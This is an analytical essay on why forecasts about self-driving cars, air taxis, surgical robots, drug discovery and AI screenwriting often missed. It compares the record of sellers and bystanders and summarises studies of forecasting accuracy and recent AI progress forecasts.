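People may have made the worst forecasts about surgery and cars because they mistook demonstrations for products, but this explanation fits the other fields less well. In surgery, one experiment on pig intestines led journalists to expect robot surgeons. Cars could already handle most ordinary driving when companies made their promises. But Uber set its dates before it had an aircraft to show, and Microsoft had not cured anyone when it made its prediction. *Sunspring* was a public demonstration of an AI screenplay, yet hardly anyone responded with a dated forecast.

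*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to confident predictions, heavy funding and then disappointment. One cause is the belief that success on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence, when the remaining steps may be of a completely different kind. In the 1980s the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that funding might collapse if promised autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". It collapsed about five years later, but the predictions that were not met by 2020 did not cause another collapse.

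Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people confuse processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | Time Brooks gives | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from 1943 to 2012 |
| Hype | No figure, but very fast | Bus adverts for AI agents, which went from none to almost everywhere in San Francisco in about a year |
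| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a car that had driven itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012, and Waymo's fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco alone. A forecaster who saw the 2012 car and expected millions by 2020 was right that the technology worked but allowed only eight years for a process that may take several decades.

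Brooks explains the mistake well, but his figures are rules of thumb. He chose the examples himself, and their end points are flexible. Linux, for example, ran a large share of the world's web servers long before Microsoft adopted it. Smartphones are an awkward counterexample, since Funk dates them from the iPhone's launch in 2007 and puts the market at $400 billion by 2015. Brooks could fairly reply that phone networks and electronics factories already existed, but then deployment time depends heavily on what is already in place. An AI chatbot needs only a computer or phone that its user probably owns, while an air taxi needs a certified aircraft, a pilot, chargers and somewhere to land.

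### Physical and digital tasks

If physical difficulty explains the errors, AI should have progressed further in writing than in surgery or driving. It is clearly further along in writing than in surgery. In 2025, professionals judged AI-written scenes acceptable, while the best surgical robots were doing parts of operations on tissue from dead animals. Driving counts against this explanation, because Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, while studios don't openly employ AI as a screenwriter.

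Older forecasts also suggest that accuracy varies with the type of technology. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The 38 forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

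Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap. A panel judged 100 forecasts made in 1967 about the end of the century and rated fewer than half as good and timely, but about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct. Albright suggested that these did better because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

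These results show that digital technology was easier to predict, not that it arrived sooner. However, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, and could not explain why.

The word "physical" may also cover several different difficulties. A surgeon can't undo a cut through an artery the way a writer can delete a bad scene, and recordings of surgical movements are much scarcer than text for training. Progress might be quick on a physical task where mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful. In 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon faster than any human, but robots still couldn't match a shop worker at folding clothes.

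### Proof of safety

If regulation explains the delays, they should vary between places with different rules. China certified EHang's pilotless aircraft in October 2023, and the United States still hasn't certified any eVTOL. But EHang's aircraft has no wings and flies short, fixed routes, so some of the difference is due to engineering. Two years after certification, EHang still lacked approval to sell tickets to the public.

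London is a better test because Waymo wanted to offer a service there that it already ran in American cities. By mid-September 2026, no company had permission to sell driverless rides in London. Waymo also had to map the city and test its cars there, but the lack of permission was enough to prevent a launch.

In some cases the technology was not ready, whatever the rules allowed. Texas passed a permissive law on driverless cars in 2017, but at the end of 2025 Tesla's paid taxis in Austin still carried safety monitors. By November 2026 Archer had yet to fly the basic manoeuvre of a winged eVTOL with a pilot on board, so its aircraft was not ready for a regulator to approve. Nobody has shown that a robot can perform a whole operation on soft tissue without help, even in a laboratory.

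Proof of safety matters most for drugs. All the major regulators require human trials, so there is no permissive country to compare against. Even without regulators, doctors would need years to find out whether a drug worked against a disease that progresses slowly. The industry knew this in 2016, so forecasters erred by ignoring the trials or hoping to shorten them.

### Professions and institutions

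The clearest case of a profession withholding consent is the Hollywood writers' contract of 2023, which stops studios from treating AI as a screenwriter. If such agreements were the main obstacle, AI should have done better in writing they don't cover. No union contract prevents a publisher from releasing an AI novel, but no openly AI-written novel seems to have become a *New York Times* bestseller. The comparison is imperfect, because copyright rules and readers' dislike of AI labels could still hold AI novels back.

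The contract also came too late to explain most of the errors. ScriptBook predicted that AI would write better scripts than people, but professionals still preferred the human scenes in a blind test. Taxi and truck drivers had no similar power to refuse, yet driverless vehicles were still late. Consent may matter more in future if studios want to use AI scripts and only the contract stops them.

### Wording

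Loose wording can explain at most the 12 predictions that came true in a narrower form. The other 20 came true late or not at all, even on a generous reading. Ford, for example, made a clear promise of a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 and missed the date.

Wording matters most when a speaker can defend a weak claim and the public hears a strong one. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) notes that a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Business Insider's forecast of 10 million "self-driving" cars had the same problem, since its definition included cars that needed an attentive driver.

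### What larger collections of forecasts show

Five fields are a small sample, so it helps to compare them with studies of hundreds of forecasts. Their results vary widely, partly because they define success differently. Fye's team and Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period in either direction, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late and still count as a success.

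| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38% to 39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, made at least ten years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period, or within a stated range | 35% |
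| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A tested system existed, or was on sale or in trial use, anywhere in the developed world | 76% (average grade) |

Kott and Perconti's forecasters look far better than the others partly because they faced an easier test. A forecast could count as correct even if no army had widely adopted the technology, and even if the technology had arrived ten years early. Kott and Perconti defend not requiring wide adoption by arguing that adoption also depends on wars and budgets. By their standard, Waymo's small service in 2020 would have counted as a complete success for a forecast of driverless taxis. Much of the gap between a good and a bad forecasting record can therefore come from whether the judge requires a working machine or widespread use at a particular time.

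The forecasting method also seemed to matter. In Mullins's study, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also concluded that models do better than expert judgement. Most of the company promises from 2015 to 2018 rested on judgement, because companies had no established trend to extend to a driverless taxi. But nearly all of Mullins's expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study, so the 16% may reflect that study more than experts in general.

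Both Fye's team and Mullins report that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which seems to contradict the record in the five fields. But Mullins could measure direction only when the forecast event had happened, as it had for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Many of the remaining 187 were presumably too optimistic, though some were about quantities such as population, for which "late" may have no clear meaning.

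The experts were probably too optimistic overall, because 39 of the 58 events they predicted had not happened. The other 19 had happened, on average about six years sooner than the experts expected, so counting only those would make the experts look too pessimistic.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why the funder learned little from Mullins's study, which it had commissioned. The problems included vague wording, missing probabilities, and a lack of studies that could show what made some forecasts more accurate. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, but Open Philanthropy did not find that baseline convincing. The studies also start from predictions, so they leave out inventions that nobody predicted.

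### Recent forecasts that were too low

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most of the errors underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

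| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
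| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

Todd attributes some of his own errors to choosing the wrong trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a constant number of points, but low scores tend to multiply. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every few months reaches 64% after five doublings, while someone who saw it rise from 2% to 4% and kept adding two points would expect 12%. Forecasts from numerical trends were more accurate than expert opinion in Mullins's data, but trends help only if the forecaster picks the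 right one and the right shape of curve.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a technology investor and former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, an AI critic with no product to promote, wrongly dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

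Brooks's time scales fit the last row of the table but not the row on revenue. Two companies reached $100 billion in annualised revenue less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Businesses bought AI much faster than forecasters expected, but it had not yet changed the economy much.

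Todd's scoring covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and about half the measures are tests or tasks on which AI companies work hard to improve. It doesn't cover robots, aircraft or drug approvals. It therefore shows only that scepticism about one kind of forecast can be a poor guide to another, not that the carmakers' critics were wrong.

### Three possible dividing lines

The errors might differ by task (digital or physical), by type of claim (capability or deployment), or by who made the prediction (someone selling the technology or a bystander). The table sorts some of the predictions by all three.

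| What the forecast was about | Sellers | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capability | AI company leaders: slightly too optimistic; ScriptBook: too optimistic | Superforecasters and AI researchers on mathematics: too pessimistic |
| Digital deployment | No clear case | Revenue: too pessimistic; GDP and jobs: about right |
| Physical capability | Airbus: a month too optimistic; Peter Kim on surgery: too optimistic | AI researchers on folding laundry: too optimistic |
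| Physical deployment | Ford, Uber and Verb: too optimistic | US surgeons: too optimistic; Brooks on taxis that stop anywhere: too pessimistic |

The errors seem to depend on who made the forecast, what it was about and when it was made. Sellers gave earlier dates than bystanders, which made them more accurate on digital capability, where progress was fast, and less accurate where progress was slow. Bystanders were mostly too pessimistic about software and often too optimistic about machines that move. But most of the digital forecasts date from 2024 to 2026 and most of the physical ones from 2015 to 2018, so the apparent difference between digital and physical tasks could partly be a difference between periods.

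The five fields don't show how much each explanation contributes. Driving, air taxis and surgery all involve physical tasks and dangerous mistakes, and companies made most of the forecasts about them. Screenwriting differs from them in all three ways, and it is also the only field where a strike led to limits on AI, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of any one difference.

Comparisons within a field are more useful because fewer things differ. Exscientia roughly kept its promise to find drug candidates faster, but neither it nor its new owner has an approved drug. The company, its software and its reasons to exaggerate were the same for finding candidates as for getting a drug approved, so the difference has to come from what happens after the search. Toyota and Nissan both promised a self-driving private car for 2020. Toyota released a limited version of its highway system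 about a year late, while Nissan still hasn't released its system for city streets. Both companies wanted to sell cars and faced similar regulators, so the difficulty of city streets is a better explanation for the different results.
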